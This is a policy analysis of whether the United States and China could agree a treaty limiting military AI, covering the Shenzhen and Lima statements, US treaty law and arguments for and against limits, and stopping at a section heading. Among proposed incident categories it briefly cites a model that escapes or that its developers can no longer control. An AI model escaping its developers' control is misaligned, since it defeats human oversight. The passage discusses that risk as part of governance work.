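# Prospects for a US-China Treaty Restricting Military Use of AI

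## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far, and what a treaty would add

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both armed forces are building it into weapons, intelligence analysis and planning. No treaty between them restricts these uses. They have made only a few public promises, most recently in November 2026, and these are not binding in international law as a treaty would be. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September 2026; elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability. The quotation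 is from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The Shenzhen statement

No joint text appears to be public, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not match Bessent's. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the English readout from China's state news agency, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's own proposal, and it covers AI of every kind. The only agreement Xinhua reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". 杨 and 王's longer Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same sentence on AI and adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field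 for closer cooperation. Neither version mentions weapons or military decisions.

Bessent may still have reported the meeting accurately. Leaders discuss more than their officials publish, and China had already endorsed a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. But when only one party has put a promise on record, the other can easily disown it later. Chinese officials could truthfully say that Xi spoke of human control in general.

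Bessent's own phrasing also shifted within the interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", but in the same sentence said that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule about any military decision would require a person to be involved even when a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles or a drone picks out and destroys a single truck, whereas a rule about major operations might let both weapons act on their own.

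Bessent did not say whether an action counts as "major" because of the number of likely deaths, the kind of target, the kind of weapon, or the risk of escalation. He also did not say when the human has to be involved. A general who orders an offensive has taken part in launching it, even if software then chooses a thousand targets without anyone's approval. "Involved" is also a weaker standard than human control, which in most of the debate means that a person makes, or can stop, a decision to use force. The exact meaning of human control is disputed, but a person who only watches a screen would hardly meet that standard, though they are arguably "involved".

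On a narrow reading, the United States could keep the Shenzhen promise without changing any of its programs. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. Reuters also mentioned "other safeguards" in the agreement but did not list them. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

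The promise also came from an administration that opposes broader rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent responded to the apparent tension by saying that keeping a human in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead.

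### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically about AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in California to hold such talks. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement, and their separate summaries focused on different problems. In theirs, the Americans discussed safe and trustworthy AI and its misuse, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which at the time were chiefly export controls on advanced chips, and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance.

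The two countries' clearest shared statement so far came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House reported that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary repeated the point. The United States had already adopted this position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, but Beijing had not previously affirmed it jointly with Washington.

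Both governments wrote down the same commitment at Lima, but it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use, and most of the AI that armed forces might put into it would work before that final decision. For example, software that classifies a radar track as an incoming missile does not decide to use nuclear weapons, but a president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to go on. The Lima wording did not define "human control" or set up any means of checking it, and Biden left office two months later.

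Under Trump, the subject returned as part of a wider effort to steady relations. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In nuclear theory, strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first, but here the phrase covers trade and almost everything else. By November, the Chinese formula, as given by Xinhua, had become "respect, fairness and reciprocity". *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, was skeptical of the framework's purpose and interpreted Xi's emphasis on it as a way to prolong the trade-war truce and gain time. It also expected the Beijing summit to be the first of four meetings between the two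 presidents in 2026.

The second was Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25. Shortly before it, the two governments held their first AI dialogue of the Trump period within their economic and trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks in Geneva, but in 2026 a trade forum has handled the subject, and the Treasury Secretary is the most prominent American speaking on it.

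At the end of the visit both governments published their results, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two nearly identical texts side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two things with "AI" in place of "SI", although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave as the date.

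Neither passage mentions military use. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides had separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That agreement does not cover the militaries' use of AI. The ministry gave few details, and at that point the two sides had only agreed to sign the memorandum.

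Xi had already used the Shenzhen formula during this White House visit. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged AI safeguards there while Trump resisted curbs. China repeated its position at Shenzhen in November. The new element was Bessent's claim that the two leaders had applied the idea to military decisions.

### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

In New York on November 10, ahead of Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

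A more specific preview came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account with ties to China's state broadcaster. It cited a person involved in the negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides had left concrete questions for November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed possible subjects. The two sides would have to define a "major risk" and grade lesser ones. They would also have to settle which incidents call for a warning, how quickly it must be given, what information it must include, and what follows if a government fails to give one. The account also wanted more countries to have a say in AI governance. Its examples of an incident are a model that escapes and one that its developers can no longer control. Both are failures of the technology itself, so they would not cover an attack that a military carries out with AI working as designed.

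It is unclear whether the November round took place. Neither of the Chinese readouts from Shenzhen mentions it. Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, on November 24, five days after the summit, with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. How the incident channel would work is equally unclear. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

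Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. The meeting is expected to focus on trade. The two sides still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of a tariff truce that they extended by only two months in September. Bessent told CNBC that the administration was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view", and Reuters did not list an AI agreement among the remaining business. The action plan from Shenzhen could in principle include a sentence on military AI. If the two governments published Bessent's formula in both languages, that would do more to establish a shared promise than anything since Lima, but it would still fall far short of a treaty.

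### Three kinds of agreement

Diplomats have several instruments for restraint, and they differ in how firmly each one binds a government.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The AI incident channel is one, and the military crisis memorandum would be another. Such a measure helps only if officials use it during a crisis, and calls on earlier US-China hotlines have sometimes gone unanswered.

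A political commitment goes further, because a government publicly promises to do or not do something. Lima is an example, and so is Shenzhen if one accepts Bessent's account. The promise has no legal force, but a government that breaks it may damage its reputation or prompt its rival to do the same. Two leaders can make such a promise in a single meeting, and their successors can easily drop it.

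A treaty creates an obligation that passes from one government to the next until a party lawfully withdraws. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the standard statement of the rules, requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith. Under the convention, the parties' intent determines whether a document is a treaty, so even a "memorandum" can be one if both governments mean it to bind them. If one side commits a material breach, the other may suspend its own performance.

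Bessent could leave "major military actions" undefined on television, but negotiators would find it very hard to do so in a treaty, because each government's lawyers would want to know which of its own programs the words prohibit. The negotiators would also have to decide on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Some treaties provide for extensive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provides for none.

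A treaty would be legally binding, but that would not guarantee compliance or determine how strict its terms were. No court can force the United States or China to obey an arms treaty, and most such treaties let a party leave after giving notice. A vague treaty without inspections may restrain a military less than a detailed political commitment that both sides find useful.

Two other sets of talks contribute to these agreements. In Track II dialogues, experts from the two countries meet unofficially, often with their governments' knowledge, to try out ideas that officials cannot yet propose. Many more states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

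### What American law requires

The US Constitution allows the president to make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 votes when all 100 are present. A president therefore almost always needs votes from the other party. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, six more than the 65 it needed. The Senate votes on a resolution giving its consent, to which it may attach conditions, and the president then completes ratification.

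Presidents often avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by concluding executive agreements, which also bind the country internationally. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act limits this option for arms control. Under 22 U.S.C. 2573, the executive branch may not take action under that act or any other that would oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", unless it uses the treaty power or Congress passes a law authorizing the step. Passing a law requires simple majorities in both houses, subject to the Senate's usual procedural obstacles. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for the interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers.

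The statute applies only to binding obligations, which is why what was agreed in Lima and Shenzhen did not go to Congress. How it would apply to a binding agreement on AI depends on the agreement's terms, and the phrase "militarily significant" is open to interpretation. A ban on a class of autonomous weapons would clearly limit armaments. A rule that a human must authorize any nuclear launch is harder to classify, because it would regulate a procedure without removing any weapons from the arsenal. An agreement to slow the development of advanced models might not affect the armed forces at all, but a president would probably need new legislation to impose it on private companies.

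Ratification is less of an obstacle in China. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify important treaties, and it does not defy the Communist Party's leadership. Washington therefore has no worry comparable to Beijing's, which is that the Senate may not approve a treaty the president has signed.

### What a treaty could restrict

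"Military AI" covers activities that have little in common, and a treaty could address one of them without touching the others.

**Nuclear launch decisions** are the narrowest candidate for a treaty and the only one on which both governments have published the same wording. A treaty could ban any system that orders a launch without a human decision. The nearest historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s designed to send launch orders if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the leadership had failed. By most accounts, a small duty crew still made the final decision. A broader rule could also cover the warning software that influences a leader's decision.

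Once activated, **autonomous weapons** select and attack targets without further human action. Some are decades old. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. A treaty might ban such weapons outright, forbid those that target people, or limit their use to a set area and length of time. Negotiators would have to decide how the treaty treats defensive systems, which must often fire faster than a person can react.

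A **decision-support system** is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to decide on. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence to identify possible targets. Because a human gives the final approval, Maven easily fits within the Shenzhen formula. But an officer who approves dozens of proposals an hour may be checking very little. A limit on these systems would have to address the quality of the human decision, perhaps by requiring independent evidence or a minimum time for review.

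For **cyber operations**, the two governments could ban using AI agents to break into each other's nuclear command networks, where a defender might mistake spying for preparation for a first strike. Bessent already complained in the CNBC interview about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Agreement would be difficult because the same access that lets an intruder read a system's data often lets the intruder disable it.

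The last candidate is the **development of the most capable models**, which a treaty might restrict to limit their military use indirectly. It could require tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, or cap the computing power a developer may use to train one. These models have both civilian and military uses, so any limit strict enough to affect an army would also affect hospitals, banks and software companies. Even so, the official dialogue has come closer to taking up testing before release than any other subject. Bessent expected to discuss it in November, and the Caixin commentary proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system.

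## The case against any treaty

Some American defense analysts think any treaty limiting military AI would be a mistake. The fullest statement of their view is Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), which the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia, published in July. Michaela Dodge studies nuclear policy there, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They want Washington to refuse an AI agreement with China and instead keep the best chips and chipmaking tools from China.

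### A capability that nobody can count

The case against any treaty begins with the political argument that the United States and China want different world orders, that AI helps a state get the one it wants, and that neither government will give up such a tool while the dispute lasts.

Cold War arms control worked by counting missiles and launchers and capping the totals. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI this way, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign or help design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference. The two countries are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, engineers and electricity, which their civilian economies also need.

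The paper also argues that China would sign an agreement and then break it. In the United States and allied countries, treaties have legal force and companies mostly comply. In China, according to the paper, the Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not comply. The paper compares this with German conduct under the Versailles Treaty, Soviet conduct in the Cold War, and China's record in trade, where it says China gained access to foreign markets while protecting its own. A country that cheated would also keep learning about the restricted technology after the country that complied had stopped.

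Third, a pact would slow the United States and help China, which is behind in foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, and in the hardware that runs them. The paper sees the same motive in Beijing's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and predicts that the organization would spread technology to China and impose regulatory delay on the United States. It cites as a precedent Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, which spread some expertise that ended up in weapons programs.

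Their alternative is to deny China the inputs to AI, since the United States and its allies control many of the scarcest ones. *AI is for Allies* (Hochberg and Gomez, 2024) had already set out a program for this, aimed at China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would ban the export of any AI hardware that has been on the market for less than ten years and of any model trained in the previous five, including by publishing it openly. Chipmaking tools, spare parts and specialty chemicals would stay off limits for at least ten years. Engineers would need an export license before working for a Chinese firm anywhere in the world, and countries that resold restricted hardware would lose their own access. China would then have to spend trillions of dollars rebuilding the whole industry alone.

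According to a note at the end of the 2026 paper, Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, and the authors then edited it. That section contains the "category error" argument and most of the case for denial. The arguments have to be judged on their merits whoever wrote them, but one is careless. The section says both governments' AI plans of July 2025 treat AI as a weapon to be counted and capped, yet it also describes American policy as an effort to win an economic and technological race.

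### Gray's paradox

The theory behind the paper comes from Colin Gray, a strategist who co-founded the institute and died in 2020. His *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) argues, according to its LibraryCat description, that arms control has never worked "because it never can". Sibylle Bauer, a scholar of conventional arms control, summarizes the paradox as arms control being "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". The United States could easily reach an arms treaty with Britain or France but doesn't need one. It might need one with China, but in Gray's theory the hostility that creates the need also prevents agreement.

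In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon policy official, argues that China and Russia are arming to displace the United States and will not bargain away the means of doing so. He accepts discussions with them but opposes negotiations, partly because Washington tends to delay or cancel the weapons programs under negotiation.

The Lima statement does not refute the paradox, because Gray's followers can say that neither government wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway.

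Gray was more cautious in a 1982 essay that the institute reprinted in Gray's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026). American negotiators of the 1970s had assumed that both superpowers wanted to spend less on arms and would welcome a cap. Gray thought this was true only of the Americans, and asked whether controlling the arms race would first require a different kind of Soviet state. But Gray also warned against jumping to the opposite conclusion, that Moscow was deliberately seeking clear superiority. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar leap when they write that Beijing "intends to cheat". Their evidence is China's behavior in trade and other states' violations of arms agreements, and they cite no Chinese plan to break an AI agreement.

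Rivals can also sign the same agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a study in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue through arms control: disarmament, a stable balance and advantage. It uses the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses, to show how one agreement can serve all three. Hostile aims therefore do not make a treaty impossible. Trachtenberg agrees that the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty for advantage, but objects that it gained one by holding back American technology. That objection is a reason to avoid bad bargains, but it does not establish that arms control must fail.

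The leading power can also seek an advantage through a treaty. In the 1920s the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan. Dodge and Hochberg do not consider an AI treaty that would lock in an American lead, though they say the United States is ahead. They would probably answer that Japan later built well beyond its limits, as Dodge (2026) notes in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a monograph on a century of arms control agreements.

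### Talks under maximum pressure

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations distrusts Beijing almost as much but wants an eventual agreement. He led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, recommended a dialogue limited strictly to safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls.

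Supporters of talks argue that both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to build a biological weapon, and that in the long run only cooperation can deal with such dangers. Supporters of pressure argue that China currently cares more about catching up. McGuire points to the Geneva talks, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. China has also never had a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing in nuclear negotiations before that crisis, and nine months afterward they signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

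McGuire does not want to wait for an AI disaster to have the same effect. McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Closing the loopholes in export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then be frightened enough to accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on American AI.

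McGuire is nearly as pessimistic about limiting military use as Dodge and Hochberg. The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear decisions was "sensible and important", McGuire writes, but nuclear use is "likely a class of one", because neither government would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. This view rules out limits on autonomous weapons or targeting software for now, but it leaves room for a firmer version of the Lima statement.

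McGuire's plan has two weak points. McGuire says that any agreement would be impossible to verify, but also that a weaker China would comply because it feared detection by superior American models. Both claims can be true only if American intelligence could find violations that no agreed inspection would reveal. McGuire also does not explain why the United States would accept limits on itself if it were two years ahead. The most likely reason is a shared fear of terrorism, but that would support restricting the release of dangerous models more than restricting military use.

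### Opposition inside the US government

Current officials have opposed limits for a different reason. They want American forces to be free to act as they see fit. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", as Hiebert notes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an essay for a Canadian research institute. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. It described future uses of AI agents ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. In February the Pentagon barred its contractors from doing business with Anthropic after the company refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

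By October, Hegseth and the heads of the armed services were presenting a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and each service will set up its own component for it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

Abroad, the United States has resisted even preliminary steps. In September, three diplomats said American and Russian opposition was endangering a CCW document that could lead to international rules on autonomous weapons (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). On November 16, both countries looked set to oppose starting negotiations on binding rules at a meeting in Geneva that week (Le Poidevin, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent's account of that meeting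 is consistent with the US position in Geneva, because a government can promise to involve humans and still refuse to let a treaty define what that means.

Officials who object to any limit on military AI would oppose a treaty even if China proved trustworthy. Better inspections might reassure people who fear Chinese cheating, but they would not address these officials' objection.

### Would China gain from a pause it ignored?

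Dodge and Hochberg say that China wants an AI agreement because it would cheat and because it is behind. The second reason depends on the first, since a pause would help China catch up only if the United States stopped and China did not. If both countries halted new training runs at the same moment, China would remain about eight months behind, and its main gain would be time to build chip factories.

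A treaty could instead set a ceiling on capability, for example by banning any model more powerful than today's best American one. Chinese developers could lawfully keep working until they caught up, and would be tempted to cheat only after that. The objection that a treaty helps the follower is therefore strong against a ceiling but weaker against a simultaneous halt.

This argument barely applies to rules on how AI is used. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons would not slow anyone's research. China could break the ban in secret, but it would gain little by giving up control of its own arsenal. It would gain more by cheating on limits on autonomous weapons, because a drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Dodge and Hochberg do not examine such rules separately. They would probably reply that a promise nobody can check has no value,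 and that signing it does harm. Dodge argues that leaders who have committed themselves to a treaty become reluctant to expose violations of it.

The claim about American law is also too broad. A court could enforce a statute carrying out a treaty against Google or Anthropic, but courts would find secret military programs much harder to police. The United States also has not always stayed in treaties that the other side broke. In his first term, Trump left two agreements that Trachtenberg says Russia had violated. Dodge replies that democracies act too slowly. Dodge grants that the Soviet Union eventually corrected one violation of the ABM Treaty, a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but attributes the correction to an earlier improvement in relations.

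Dodge's conclusion leaves a little room for treaties. In the monograph, Dodge recommends that a "red team" challenge the assumptions of every American negotiation, and that Congress demand a list of likely violations with a planned response to each. Dodge thinks the United States is probably safer without arms treaties "as typically practiced to date", which is less absolute than the title of the paper on AI.

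### If the lead runs out

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints have a "half-life" of five to ten years, and think proper enforcement could achieve the longer figure. They also report that the present controls leak badly. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg see these cases as reasons for stricter controls. Stricter controls would require years of cooperation from allied governments and from companies that profit from the trade.

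Washington has not consistently pursued denial, so full denial is still a proposal, much like the treaty it is meant to replace. In 2026 the US government eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. By the time of the May summit, it had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

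Even strict chip controls would leave much of military AI unrestricted. A weapon like the Harpy does not need an advanced language model. Hiebert reports that researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests issued since 2022, a period largely covered by American chip controls. They found prototypes for piloting unmanned combat vehicles and for finding and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. Export controls also do not limit how American forces use AI, so they do not protect against an American error in a crisis.

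If the lead is going to shrink, Washington's bargaining position is strongest before that happens. McGuire's plan would use this advantage by widening the lead first to get an agreement later. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that China would break the agreement as soon as the balance shifted, and that the United States can renew its lead by "going as quickly as possible". That answer is consistent, but it requires the United States to stay ahead indefinitely. Another difficulty is Gray's finding that the Soviet Union seldom matched American weapons one by one, but that major shifts in American defense spending were eventually reflected in its own. If Beijing behaves the same way, a faster American effort will eventually bring a faster Chinese one.

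## The case for limited safeguards first

Many specialists who think a treaty is out of reach for now still want the United States and China to negotiate about military AI. They worry less about Chinese cheating than about an unintended war, which might begin if one military mistakes the other's malfunctioning machine for an attack. To lower that risk, they propose small steps, mostly confidence-building measures that leave both arsenals unchanged. According to the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the present climate, but sees broad agreement that humans must control the use of force and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control.

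### What the two sides would discuss

Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, addressed proposals to Trump in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They suggested handing the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to working-level experts, who would settle what human control requires in practice. They also wanted to extend the talks to conventional weapons, starting with questions such as what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target or when two countries' autonomous ships collide.

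Stokes and Remler call military AI the "most tractable" AI issue between the two countries, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Their view is largely compatible with McGuire's doubt that either side would give up military advantages, because they mainly want each side to explain its systems and agree on what to do when one fails.

*Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), by Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a London research institute, starts from China's refusal to discuss the size of its arsenal. Messmer proposes that one government describe how it thinks the other's new systems could lead to nuclear escalation, and that the other then comment on or correct the description. The two governments could also add emergencies caused by AI to their crisis protocols and exercises, which might lead to an "AI hotline".

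In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published paired proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a Track II dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The victim of such an attack might not know whether anyone had ordered it. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of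 autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

Sisson's rule would still permit a cyberattack on nuclear command if a person ordered it. A few months earlier, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) had suggested going further by having both countries commit not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks, including by corrupting their data. But many parts of those networks also serve conventional forces or civilians, and Jiang acknowledges that the two sides would first have to work out which parts to spare.

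Some Chinese supporters of dialogue want it to move more slowly. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recommends deepening the existing agreement on principles "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". The talks on conventional weapons that Stokes and Remler propose could therefore meet resistance even from Chinese experts who favor cooperation.

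An obvious objection is that these measures restrain neither country, and the political scientist Erica Lonergan accepts much of that description. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) writes that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and that they have no means of enforcement or verification. They are therefore not arms control, and Lonergan thinks it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures.

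Limited safeguards are a reasonable answer if the danger is misunderstanding, since governments can clear up a misunderstanding without giving up weapons. They also make cheating less of a problem, because a country that breaks a promise to share information gains less than one that secretly keeps a banned weapon. But they offer little protection against a deliberate attack, or against software that works exactly as designed and makes a war move faster than commanders can follow.

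### A collision at sea

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol vessel, steered by its own software, hits a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea at night. The Chinese captain saw the vessel turn toward the frigate and got no answer on the radio. The software may have misjudged the frigate's course, someone may have fed it false position signals, or an American commander may have ordered the vessel to ram. A second uncrewed vessel is now approaching, perhaps to help the first, and the captain has a few minutes to decide whether to fire on it. The American operators have lost their data link and know no more than the captain does.

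In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz described several relevant measures, including a proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement" partly modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

With **notification** before the voyage, the Chinese navy would have known that autonomous vessels were coming and could have asked how they behave. The captain would have been better prepared for odd maneuvers and silence on the radio. But Washington does not accept that its warships need to give China notice before passing through waters China claims, and it would not want a safety measure to suggest otherwise. Scharre and Horowitz see a similar problem with closing some areas to autonomous systems, since accidents are most dangerous where governments disagree about territory.

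**Marking** would help once the frigate had the vessel in sight. Special lights, paint or a radio signal would show that software was steering, so the captain would not mistake silence for hostility. However, a captain who knows that nobody is aboard may be more willing to shoot. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, which it would hardly have done to a crewed vessel. Markings can also mislead, because many systems switch between levels of autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be worse than none.

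**Agreed rules of conduct** could have prevented the collision, for instance by requiring autonomous vessels to keep a set distance from warships. The Chinese navy could tell whether American vessels followed such a rule by watching them, even though it cannot inspect their code.

The rules could also cover the use of weapons, but the proposals conflict on this point. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests a mutual pledge that no weapon will fire in a peacetime encounter without a human's authorization. His suggestion appears in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange among American and Chinese members of the Track II dialogue. Scharre and Horowitz mention another option, in which each country declares that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If the captain shot at the second vessel, it would return fire at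 once under their rule. Under Kahl's, it would have to wait for an operator who has lost contact with it. Kahl's rule is safer in this case, but it leaves the vessel defenseless whenever an enemy jams the link, so a navy may be reluctant to accept it.

Written rules may also fail to change behavior. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea, but Scharre and Horowitz note that incidents continued.

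After the collision, a **hotline** would let American officers say that nobody had ordered it and that they were trying to recall the second vessel. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, wants such a channel used only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, with blame left for later. Xiao and colleagues include Qi's short template for the message: the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and steps taken to contain the problem. In this case the Americans could at first fill in only half of it. Kahl adds that the two sides would need a way to check that a voice or text on the line was not an AI forgery.

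The larger doubt is whether anyone in China would answer a hotline call. Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that Chinese officials avoid communicating until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". An answer that takes even an hour comes too late for the captain, but it could still matter to leaders in Beijing who are deciding whether to retaliate. A hotline is therefore more likely to help contain an incident than to prevent the first shot.

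In the following weeks, the two navies could hold a **joint review**. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, propose a standing body for this purpose. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and examine incidents afterward. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defense channels to handle military AI "in the physical world". Jiang suggests borrowing from how the International Civil Aviation Organization handles accident investigations. A review could lead the Americans to fix the fault, but they would probably have to show the Chinese navy some of the vessel's records to convince it. Kahl warns that such openness can expose real weaknesses and encourage spying.

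### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles

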